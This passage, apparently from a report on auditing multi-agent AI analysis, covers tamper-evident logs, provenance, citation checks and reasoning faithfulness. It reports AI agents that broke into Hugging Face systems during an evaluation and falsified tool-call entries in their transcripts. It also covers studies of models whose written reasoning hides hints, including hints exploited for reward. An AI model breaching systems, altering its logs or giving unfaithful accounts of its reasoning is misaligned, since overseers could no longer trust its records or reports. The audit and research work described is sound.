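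The forger cannot change a copy of the last hash that somebody else holds. If the ministry had sent the number 58 to the committee's clerk on the day of the assessment, the clerk could compare it with the 30 at the end of the altered log. One number protects all three records, since a change to any of them would alter it. (In the toy version a forger could hunt for a different record that still led to 58, as there are only 97 possible hashes. SHA-256 has about 10^77.)

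The outside copy also protects the end of the log. Deleting record 3 would leave a shorter chain that is still valid, but the clerk would notice because it would end in 93 instead of 58. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can detect a truncated log by recalculating the chain, but the chain alone does not reveal that its last records are missing.

The ministry should send the hash before it releases the assessment, because it can still rewrite the log until the hash is sent. Secrecy is little obstacle, because the clerk could not reconstruct a long log from its SHA-256 hash.

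### A proposed format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is one of the most detailed proposals for recording agents' actions. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. The format specifies how software must write out a record before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash. Software must also mark each record as written before, during or after the action. The timing matters because a log written afterwards can show that an agent did not open a file, but not that a control stopped it.

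The document is an individual draft, not a standard. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the March version of Sharif's draft shows that none of the organisation's publication streams has taken it up, and the August revision carries the usual notice to cite it only as "work in progress". The architecture from Kühlewind and Birkholz has the same status. The IETF has also shown little interest in the subject so far. In July it declined a request for a session on auditing agents, which Kühlewind (2026) made in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. An agency can borrow from these drafts, but it cannot claim to comply with an agreed standard.

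Sharif's format would suit payments better than analysis. To protect privacy, it bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores their hashes instead. The committee would see that the planning agent had delegated a task, but it would see a 64-character string instead of the instructions containing the phrase "the growing risk of a ban". If the ministry later produced the instructions, the hash would show whether they were genuine. The ministry could produce them only if it had kept them in a separate store, which the format allows but does not require.

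Each record's parent field points to the previous record in the chain, so it shows the order of events but not which extract a draft relied on. A chain can't branch, so when the ministry's two search agents work in parallel, each needs its own chain, and the record of the delegation has to point to both. If one of those pointers is missing, an auditor could verify every chain they received without realising that another existed.

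Deleting a record from any hash chain is awkward because it looks like tampering. Sharif handles privacy requests by replacing the record with a marker that gives the date and reason for the deletion and keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. The ministry could abuse this to destroy an embarrassing record, but the deletion would be visible and the ministry would have to give a reason.

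### A real investigation with incomplete records

A hash chain with an outside copy shows that nobody has changed the log since the ministry sent the hash, but not that a record was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded every event. A 2026 case shows how much these gaps can matter.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) measures how much of the agents' activity those records contained.

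The researchers worked mainly from transcripts, each of which logged one agent's actions and written reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the researchers took a random sample of messages that agents had left outside their transcripts and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%, though the true share was probably a little higher.

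For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the message store. Some were already in the first set, and the researchers now had about 1,300 in total. They traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to a specific logged action. For six more they found the likely agent but not the action, and they could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

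The researchers used these records to establish the order of the main events, identify the two models behind virtually all the activity, and estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the message store and 700 had joined the attack. They could often trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it.

Working out when each action happened took a lot of work because the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. The researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as in a reply from a website, and estimated the other times from those. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A time field in every record would have made this work unnecessary.

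Other gaps could not be filled by any method. Some agents' computing environments reset during the run, which wiped recent activity from the transcripts, and other transcripts stopped early. METR could not determine why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12. Messages from before July 6 were lost when OpenAI replaced the software that held them as part of a reasonable fix for a security problem.

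Agents had also tampered with tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so those transcripts contained false entries. The researchers discovered this only on their third visit, when they had the larger set. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries as securely as the true ones.

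METR also could not rule out that messages were changed after they were written. By July 20, when OpenAI copied the message collection, agents had gained access that probably let them edit or delete messages. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the collection to an outsider every evening, METR could have checked whether the messages covered by each hash had changed since.

Throughout, the investigators depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating. They could ask for data but could not search its systems themselves, and they relied on its assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, although they saw no sign that it had. They also had AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents made mistakes, so the investigators' account may omit things that the records contained.

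The parliamentary committee could borrow Kühlewind and Birkholz's best idea, which was to check the log against records that someone else had kept. The model's supplier presumably billed the ministry for a certain number of calls, and the committee can check whether that number matches the 240 in the log. The database providers may have their own lists of the documents the search agents opened. If a provider's list has 75 documents and the log has 60, the log is incomplete, even if its hashes are valid. This check fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if everyone who keeps records colludes, as Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge for their own architecture.

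### Full and selective logging

Saving storage is a weak reason for the ministry to log less. Its 1.2 million tokens come to about five megabytes of plain text, about the size of a phone photo. Copies of the 60 documents would add more, but a government department could easily store them. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day, without the underlying text, would fill at most 7.2 gigabytes in a year before compression. Storage costs become a serious concern for services that handle millions of requests, not for a unit writing two-page assessments.

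The choice has a much larger effect on what the committee could find out:

| What the software keeps | What the committee could establish |
|---|---|
| The full text of every prompt, document, handoff and output | What the planning agent told the others, and what the search agent left out of its extract |
| Times, agents, types of event and hashes | That the planning agent gave an instruction, and whether a copy produced later is genuine |
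| Errors and the final assessment | Whether anything crashed |

*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from the cloud provider AWS for customers who build agents, lists logging only errors as a common mistake. An error log would be especially unhelpful in the ministry's case because nothing in the run failed technically. If the search agent dropped the words "according to one unnamed official", the software would have recorded a successful step.

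A well-designed log is most likely to fail the committee because its records are deleted too soon. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. These periods are sensible for most software and cut costs. But prompts and handoffs look like debugging data to an engineer. If the ministry classified them that way, it would delete them within two weeks, more than five months before anyone knew whether the forecast was right. Sharif's six-month minimum for ordinary systems is barely better, since it would end at about the same time as the forecast period.

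The case for full logging is that reviewers may ask questions nobody anticipated, and an agency cannot later recover what it chose not to log. A designer who expected the committee to ask about the 14 cited documents might not have kept the other 46. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, but the company could make a broader selection because it still had the rest.

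There are good arguments against logging full text. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring metadata over raw text to limit the personal and sensitive material in the log, and AWS advises removing personal information before storage. A full log is also a tempting target for spies and can make analysts more guarded. Metadata may well be the right default for a bank's chatbot, but in intelligence and policy analysis the text is the evidence. Removing names automatically could delete the identity of the official whose statement supports the whole forecast.

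The ministry can meet some of these concerns without logging less. It could keep the hashes and metadata in the main log, put the full text in a restricted store, and have an outside body hold the latest hash. It could safely discard response times, running costs and duplicate text. But it should keep the text at least as long as the hashes. If it deleted the text after 90 days and kept the hashes for a year, a committee that began work in the seventh month could prove that the planning agent had given an instruction but could not read it.

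## Tracing each claim back to its source

If the ministry keeps the full text of its log, the committee can pick a sentence from the assessment and work backwards from it. For example, the sentence "The foreign mining ministry has drafted an export order" cites a trade journal. The log contains the article, the sentence and every text in between, among hundreds of other records. The committee can find the right ones by following each record's parent steps, but it needs standard terms to describe the sentence's history.

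### The PROV model

*PROV-DM*, a general model for such histories published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a web page, an extract or a draft. An activity, such as a search or a model call, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an entity or activity. This meaning is broader than the usual one in AI, since it covers the ministry and its duty analyst as well as the eight AI agents.

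PROV-DM defines a range of relations between them, and six are enough for the ministry's case:

| PROV relation | Meaning | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity drew on an entity | The summarising step used the article |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The summarising step produced the extract |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another | The extract came from the article |
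| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | Search agent 2 did the summarising |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The draft is the drafting agent's |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent worked for another | Search agent 2 worked for the analysis unit |

With these relations, the history of the sentence about the export order looks like this:

1. Search agent 2 fetches the journal's web page, which produces a stored copy of the article.
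2. The same agent summarises the stored copy in a four-line extract.
3. The reliability agent uses the extract to produce a rating of the journal.
4. The drafting agent uses the extract, the rating and much else to produce a draft that contains the sentence.
5. The editing agent uses the draft to produce the final text.
6. The duty analyst reads the final text and approves it.

Reading the arrow as "was derived from", the committee can follow the claim back in one line:

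`final sentence → draft sentence → extract → stored copy → web page`

Every link in that line is accurate, but the sentence is misleading. The article attributed the news to one unnamed official, and the search agent left this out of its extract. Derivation in PROV means only that one text came from another, whether the agent summarised the article well or badly.

The line also looks more precise than the log can support. The drafting agent received dozens of extracts in one model call and returned the whole draft, so the software can link the draft to the full set of extracts but can't link a single sentence to a single extract. The only link between this sentence and this article is the citation, which the drafting agent wrote itself.

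W3C's *PROV Primer* defines provenance records broadly enough to include anything that influenced an object. Logging software can show that a model call received an extract, but not whether the extract influenced the agent's output.

### What current systems record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what AI agents do and what evidence they rely on. It groups links into three kinds by their origin. The software that runs the agents logs some links, such as that a search agent fetched an article. A person or a model infers others afterwards, such as that the article supports a sentence. The agents declare the rest themselves, for example by citing a source, and Wang and colleagues consider these declared links the weakest kind.

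Their scheme has nine relations, and all but two, support and contradiction, have counterparts in PROV. PROV describes how people and software produce things, and more detailed logging wouldn't show whether one text supports another.

The survey found that existing systems tend to trace claims only partially. Tools that check individual claims mostly compare the final answer with its source documents, without checking what agents passed to each other. Those handoffs are kept by tools that record whole runs, but the records often don't show which text supported which claim. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence to final answer. The descriptions of the recording tools also don't mention protection against tampering.

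Provenance across several agents is especially understudied. Some researchers have built methods for finding the agent that caused a task to fail, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody has linked these methods to the evidence for individual claims. The ministry would need to trace both the agent and the evidence, since its run had no technical failure and the committee doubts particular sentences.

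These gaps may be smaller than they look, because Wang and colleagues could have missed a system that does more. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works and coded it themselves without an independent check. They recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on checking whether sources support the claims and on being able to rerun parts of the work. This advice is sensible even if they missed some systems, since logging every token would cost more without providing either.

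### Whether the source exists

A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, because the source doesn't support the claim, or because the model got the claim from somewhere else. Each failure needs its own test. The easiest test is whether the source exists, and a program can do most of that checking.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested the page at each web address that AI systems had cited. When a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and counted the address as invented if it didn't.

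By this measure, ten commercial systems invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited. Two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together these two invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The agents' combined rate is high because Google's agent, which supplied most of their addresses, invented 13.3%. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models, so the combined rate doesn't show that longer research makes things worse.

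The true rates could be lower, since the archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed. The ten systems are also old by now. More encouragingly, Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. (A much smaller model used the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.)

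The ministry can use an even simpler test because its log lists the 60 documents the agents retrieved. A program can check whether each of the 14 citations points to a document on that list. If one doesn't, no agent retrieved the source during the run, so the drafting agent must have cited it from memory or made it up.

The existence of a cited source is only weak evidence that it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that the agents had invented only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers for papers and clinical trials, or 0.7%. But in a full-text check of 149 citations, 16.1% didn't support the claim. That figure would be higher if partial support counted as failure, though people who spot-checked a sample objected to fewer citations. *ReportBench* (2025) found that commercial research agents also sometimes linked to nonexistent pages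 and sometimes misreported real ones.

### Whether the source supports the claim

When a multi-agent system cites a source that doesn't support its claim, it helps to know which agent made the error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source research systems by comparing each agent's output with its input.

A language model checked each sentence by looking for passages in the agent's input that fully supported it. If it found none, it counted the sentence as a hallucination. If it found any, it checked whether they carried citations and whether the agent had passed those citations on. A "mistake" in the results can therefore be a true sentence with a missing citation.

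Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 research tasks and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent from each. These are the shares of sentences with a mistake:

| Agent's job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting from or summarising one document | 3.8% | 0.9–6.4% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
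| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents were fairly reliable when they handled one document at a time and much less reliable when they combined several. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the final report to their origin and found that 84.7% arose with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

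These figures are approximate. People who labelled 50 of the sentences agreed with the automated method 76% of the time. The diagnosis still led Hirsch and colleagues to two easy fixes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they replaced the research notes with raw extracts from the sources. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by 5%, and the reports didn't get worse.

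In the ministry's pipeline, the drafting agent has the riskiest job because it merges dozens of extracts into two pages. But testing an agent against its own input doesn't catch errors already in that input. The drafting agent would pass this test on the sentence about the export order, because the extract it received already left out the unnamed official. A reviewer should therefore also compare the final sentence with the original article. If that comparison reveals an omission, the tests of individual agents can show where it occurred.

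### Whether the source led to the claim

A source can fully support a claim that the model did not get from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the claim also depended on the source. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question.) A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not depend on the passage. The paper calls this post-rationalisation.

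A drafting agent can take a claim from its training data and then find an article to match, much as human analysts sometimes write a paragraph from memory and find the reference afterwards. This hardly matters for a fact like the capital of Germany, but it matters more when a committee wants to know what a forecast was based on. The real basis for the claim may be several years old, and nobody can inspect it.

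In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a small edit to a passage could change which passage a model cites. A model answered a question from five passages and gave one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's sentence into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the same question again. In one case, the model correctly said Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

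The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. The model never cited those passages for those sentences without the pasted words, so the words must have caused the change. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often, so this training hadn't made their citations more reliable.

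Khan and Bhuyan describe these as citations to sources the model didn't use, which their evidence doesn't quite establish. The experiment shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but the model may still have got the answer from the article about Ledger the first time.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the changed fact, and on memory if it still gave the original.

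Six small open models drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their testable claims from memory rather than from the passages. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as they did to claims from the passages, so a reader would have had no reason to treat the two differently.

How often a model answers from memory instead of the source depends on how large a change the researchers make, so no single figure is the true rate. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years. That rose to 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century, presumably because the new dates were so implausible. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model reported the altered date, gave the correct one and disputed the source. This test may therefore be hard to use on today's much larger models.

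Abbas and colleagues also tried automated support checkers, which did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They argue that this is inevitable, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is true of ordinary documents but doesn't explain their own result, because they had changed the date in every passage. The cited passage therefore conflicted with the claim, and a good checker should have flagged it. The checkers they used seem to have been bad at spotting wrong dates as well.

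They then compared ten ways to detect, without altering the passages, which claims came from the model's memory. The best method compared the model's probabilities for its answer with and without the passages, but it still wasn't accurate enough to act on. For now, anyone who wants to know whether a source influenced a claim has to rerun the system with something changed.

The ministry can at least narrow down where to look. If the draft export order is more recent than the model's training data, the claim about it can't have come from that data. But the training data could easily be the source of a background sentence, such as one saying that the country has restricted mineral exports before.

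### Deloitte's references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report is dated July 4, 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of problems with the report's references. The department has since released the correspondence.

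According to the journalist, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams didn't appear to exist either. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to justify a point about modular system design, but Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

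An existence test, such as a few minutes' search of a library catalogue, would have caught the two books and the missing article. Carney's article was harder to catch because the author, journal and issue were all real. A careful search would have shown that the title was wrong, but only a person or program that compared the article with the report would have noticed that it was about something else. Catching the error in the report's summary of a federal court case, which Deloitte later had to correct, would have required the same kind of comparison.

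In a letter of September 8, DEWR noted that Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that Deloitte had confirmed these tools "likely contributed to the errors". The department complained that nobody had told it this at the time; Deloitte's staff had described the problem as poorly transcribed references. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

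Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may be true, but if the findings didn't depend on the cited works, the references gave readers a false idea of what the findings were based on. If a tool had instead garbled references to real works that Deloitte relied on, Deloitte should have been able to identify those works. Garbling is possible, since Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the missing books. A log of the documents that Deloitte's staff and tools opened could have helped show which explanation was right.

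### Curveball and false corroboration

A claim can pass all three tests and still have far less evidence behind it than its citations suggest. Suppose the sentence about the export order cites five articles. All five exist and support the sentence, and the drafting agent relied on them. If four of the articles are rewrites of the fifth, the ministry is counting one piece of evidence five times.

The best-known intelligence failure of this kind involved an Iraqi asylum seeker, codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Prados (2007) assembled the public record in *The Record on Curveball*. An important part of it comes from the 2005 findings of the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush created.

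Curveball told his story to German intelligence. The Germans passed it to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which shared it with the CIA. Each handoff moved the claim further from the people who could question him. The Germans refused to let the CIA speak to him, and only one American official met him before the war. The DIA's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball without trying to find out whether he was credible. Its officials told the commission that they were only a conduit and that judging the source was the analysts' job.

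In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed their claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but apart from the source code-named Curveball, there were only three people with one report each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator five months earlier but had never recalled the report, so analysts began to use it again. Another later took back his story.

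In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated Curveball's eyewitness account. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and concluded that he had made it up. By then his story had affected other judgments. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons had rested on confidence about its biological weapons.

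In the Curveball case, the support from allied services is a better example of false corroboration than the other three informants, who seem to have been separate people. A CIA memo from December 2002 noted that several of these services had judged Curveball credible, but at least one of them was relying on reports from Curveball himself.

A provenance graph would have shown that nearly every report on the mobile laboratories came from one man, and searching it for everything derived from the fabricator's report would have turned up the October 2002 assessment. The agencies couldn't run such a search, and the commission complained in 2005 that they still had no electronic way to tell which finished assessments relied on which source.

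The IC Chief Information Officer's *Source Citations* specifies how agencies should encode the citations in their products so that software can read them. One aim is to make it easier to trace judgments back to the information that agencies collected. If an agency recalled a report, it could in principle search for every product that cited the report. But the search would miss an assessment that relied on the report without citing it, or one that cited a summary of it instead.

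### Counting origins instead of documents

A short calculation shows how much false corroboration can matter. Take the claim that the foreign mining ministry has drafted an export order. Suppose the ministry starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that it is true. Each article has a likelihood ratio of 3, which means that the article is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. When the articles are independent, the ratios multiply:

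`final odds = starting odds × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1`

Odds of 243 to 1 are a probability of 243/244, or 99.6%. But if the five articles trace back to only two original reports, the other three reporters would have copied the story whether or not it was true. Each of their articles therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The odds are then 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

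| Independent origins | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |

The fall from 99.6% to 90% means the chance that the claim is false has risen from 0.4% to 10%, making it about 24 times as high. Real cases are less clear-cut. For example, a reporter who phones the mining ministry before repeating the story adds some evidence, so that article's ratio would lie between 1 and 3.

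The effect on the final forecast can be much smaller. Suppose a ban has a 75% chance if the order exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Counting five origins gives a forecast of about 75%, and counting two gives about 70%. Both count as "likely", so the ministry should convey the difference by expressing lower confidence when the case depends on two reports instead of five.

A program can find some shared origins by following the derivation links back from each piece of evidence. For example, if both search agents fetched the same article and each wrote an extract, the drafting agent would have received what looked like two sources, but the graph would link both extracts to the same web page.

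Copying between newspapers is harder to find because it happened before any agent fetched the articles, so the log begins with five separate web pages. A program can look for signs of copying, such as links to an earlier article, identical quotations or long runs of the same words. Some of its inferences will be wrong, so a person should check the ones that matter to a key judgment.

Some shared origins don't appear in the log. One official could have briefed all five reporters, who each wrote the story in different words and credited "a person familiar with the matter". The graph would then show five origins, and the ministry would calculate 99.6% when the right figure was 75%. Training can also hide a shared origin. If several agents run on the same model and make the same background claim from memory, the model may have learned it from one old article, in which case their agreement would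 add no evidence.

More logging wouldn't solve this, because the missing information is outside the pipeline. Someone at the ministry would have to ask the reporters how they got the story, and the reporters might well refuse to say. Until the ministry knows more, it should record the origin of each article as unknown and give the claim's probability as a range, from 75% if one official was behind all five articles to 99.6% if every reporter had a separate source.

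## Judging whether written reasoning shows why a model reached its answer

Even if the ministry knew where every article came from, it would not know why the agents settled on 70%. Suppose the agent arguing for a ban wrote in its reasoning that domestic stocks of the mineral were falling, that the country had restricted exports before and that an election was four months away, and then gave 80%. The committee can read this as the explanation for the 80% only if the text reflects the process that produced the number.

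### Plausible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

Reasoning is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if the factors it states are the ones that produced the answer. It is monitorable for a given behaviour if a reader can use it to detect that behaviour, even if it is incomplete.

Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose the agent wrote "the planner thinks the risk is growing" but attributed its whole estimate to the falling stocks. If the planner's phrase was the main influence on the estimate, the account is unfaithful. A reviewer looking for slanted instructions would still find the phrase and could investigate it.

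Plausible written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models to write an arithmetic expression, a simplified version of it and the answer. A model could get the answer from the simplified version or directly from the original expression, and the finished text would look the same. The researchers could tell which version the model had used only by changing the simplified one and checking whether the answer changed.

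In a position paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements for faithful reasoning:

| Requirement | Meaning | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step affects the answer | If the text said that stocks were rising, the estimate should change |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the stated reasoning | The agent should not have settled on 80% for some other reason and found arguments afterwards |
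| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | If the planning agent's phrase raised the estimate, the text should say so |
| Soundness | The steps follow the standards of good reasoning | The text should give a good reason why an election makes a ban more likely |

Under these requirements, the written reasoning must identify the important causes of the answer and correctly describe how they led to it, but it need not include every internal calculation.

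Barez and colleagues call soundness and the other three conditions necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. For an audit trail, an accurate record of bad reasoning is far more useful than a sound argument that played no part in the answer.

Completeness is the hardest requirement to check from the text. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a memorised table with an approximate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, and nothing in that reply would have made a reader suspicious.

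Researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation anyway. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 217 of them relied on the reasoning text to show what a model was doing internally.

### Testing with biased prompts and damaged reasoning

Miles Turpin and colleagues developed one of the main tests of written reasoning in 2023. They changed a prompt in a way that should not affect the answer, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the reasoning mentioned the change. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering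 and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

*The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* points out that this refutes the simplest picture, in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. But the reasoning could still have affected the answer. A biased prompt could lead a model to write a one-sided argument, and the model could then follow that argument to its conclusion. In the ministry's case, the phrase about "the growing risk of a ban" might have led an analysis agent to list three reasons for a ban and none against. Those reasons would then have affected the estimate, but they would be an incomplete account of how the agent reached it.

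Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2023, edited the reasoning instead of the question. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, lists their four tests:

- They cut the reasoning short, or left it out, and asked for the answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed.
- They rephrased the reasoning while keeping its meaning.
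- They replaced it with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is cut short, altered to include a mistake or replaced with filler text, the model probably didn't need the written steps. If rephrasing the reasoning changes the answer, the model may have relied on something in the wording other than its meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that models depended on their written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a result on arithmetic problems is weak evidence about forecasts.

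Mehta applied the first test to four recent models and 100 school maths problems. When each model solved a problem once, its answer without reasoning differed from its answer with reasoning in only 26% to 54% of cases. The cases where the answers matched are hard to interpret, because a person who can answer a sum instantly may still genuinely work through it on paper. The figures may also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta drew five solutions per problem instead of one, although drawing more solutions shouldn't change the average for a single solution.

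In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied Turpin's approach to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

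In Anthropic's tests, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning modestly more honest, but the improvement then stopped. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### The 2026 studies

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers release the model files for others to run. Each model answered 498 questions, once with no hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One kind only reordered the options and rarely worked. With the other five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

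Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and it classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a more lenient judge may explain the gap.

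*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared Sonnet's verdicts with those of another method on the same 10,276 cases. That method counted the hint as acknowledged if the reasoning contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor suggested". If it found no such phrase, three other AI models voted on the case.

| What the hint said | Cases | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrases and votes |
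|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

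The two methods disagree most about the professor. In 883 cases the phrase-and-vote method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Rankings changed as well. Qwen3.5-27B came first by phrases and votes, with 98.9%, but seventh by Sonnet's verdict, with 68.3%. (Young also reports 74.4% for a search for phrases alone, but the separate figures for each hint imply about 82%, so that result is less reliable.)

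The two methods disagree because a model can mention a professor's view without showing that the view affected its answer. For example, it might write that the professor favours option B, discuss the chemistry at length and choose B. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor, and could reasonably conclude that the text doesn't show this. The higher figure is closer to measuring monitorability and the lower one to measuring faithfulness. If a supplier told the ministry that its model's reasoning was "95% faithful", the ministry should ask what counted as an acknowledgement.

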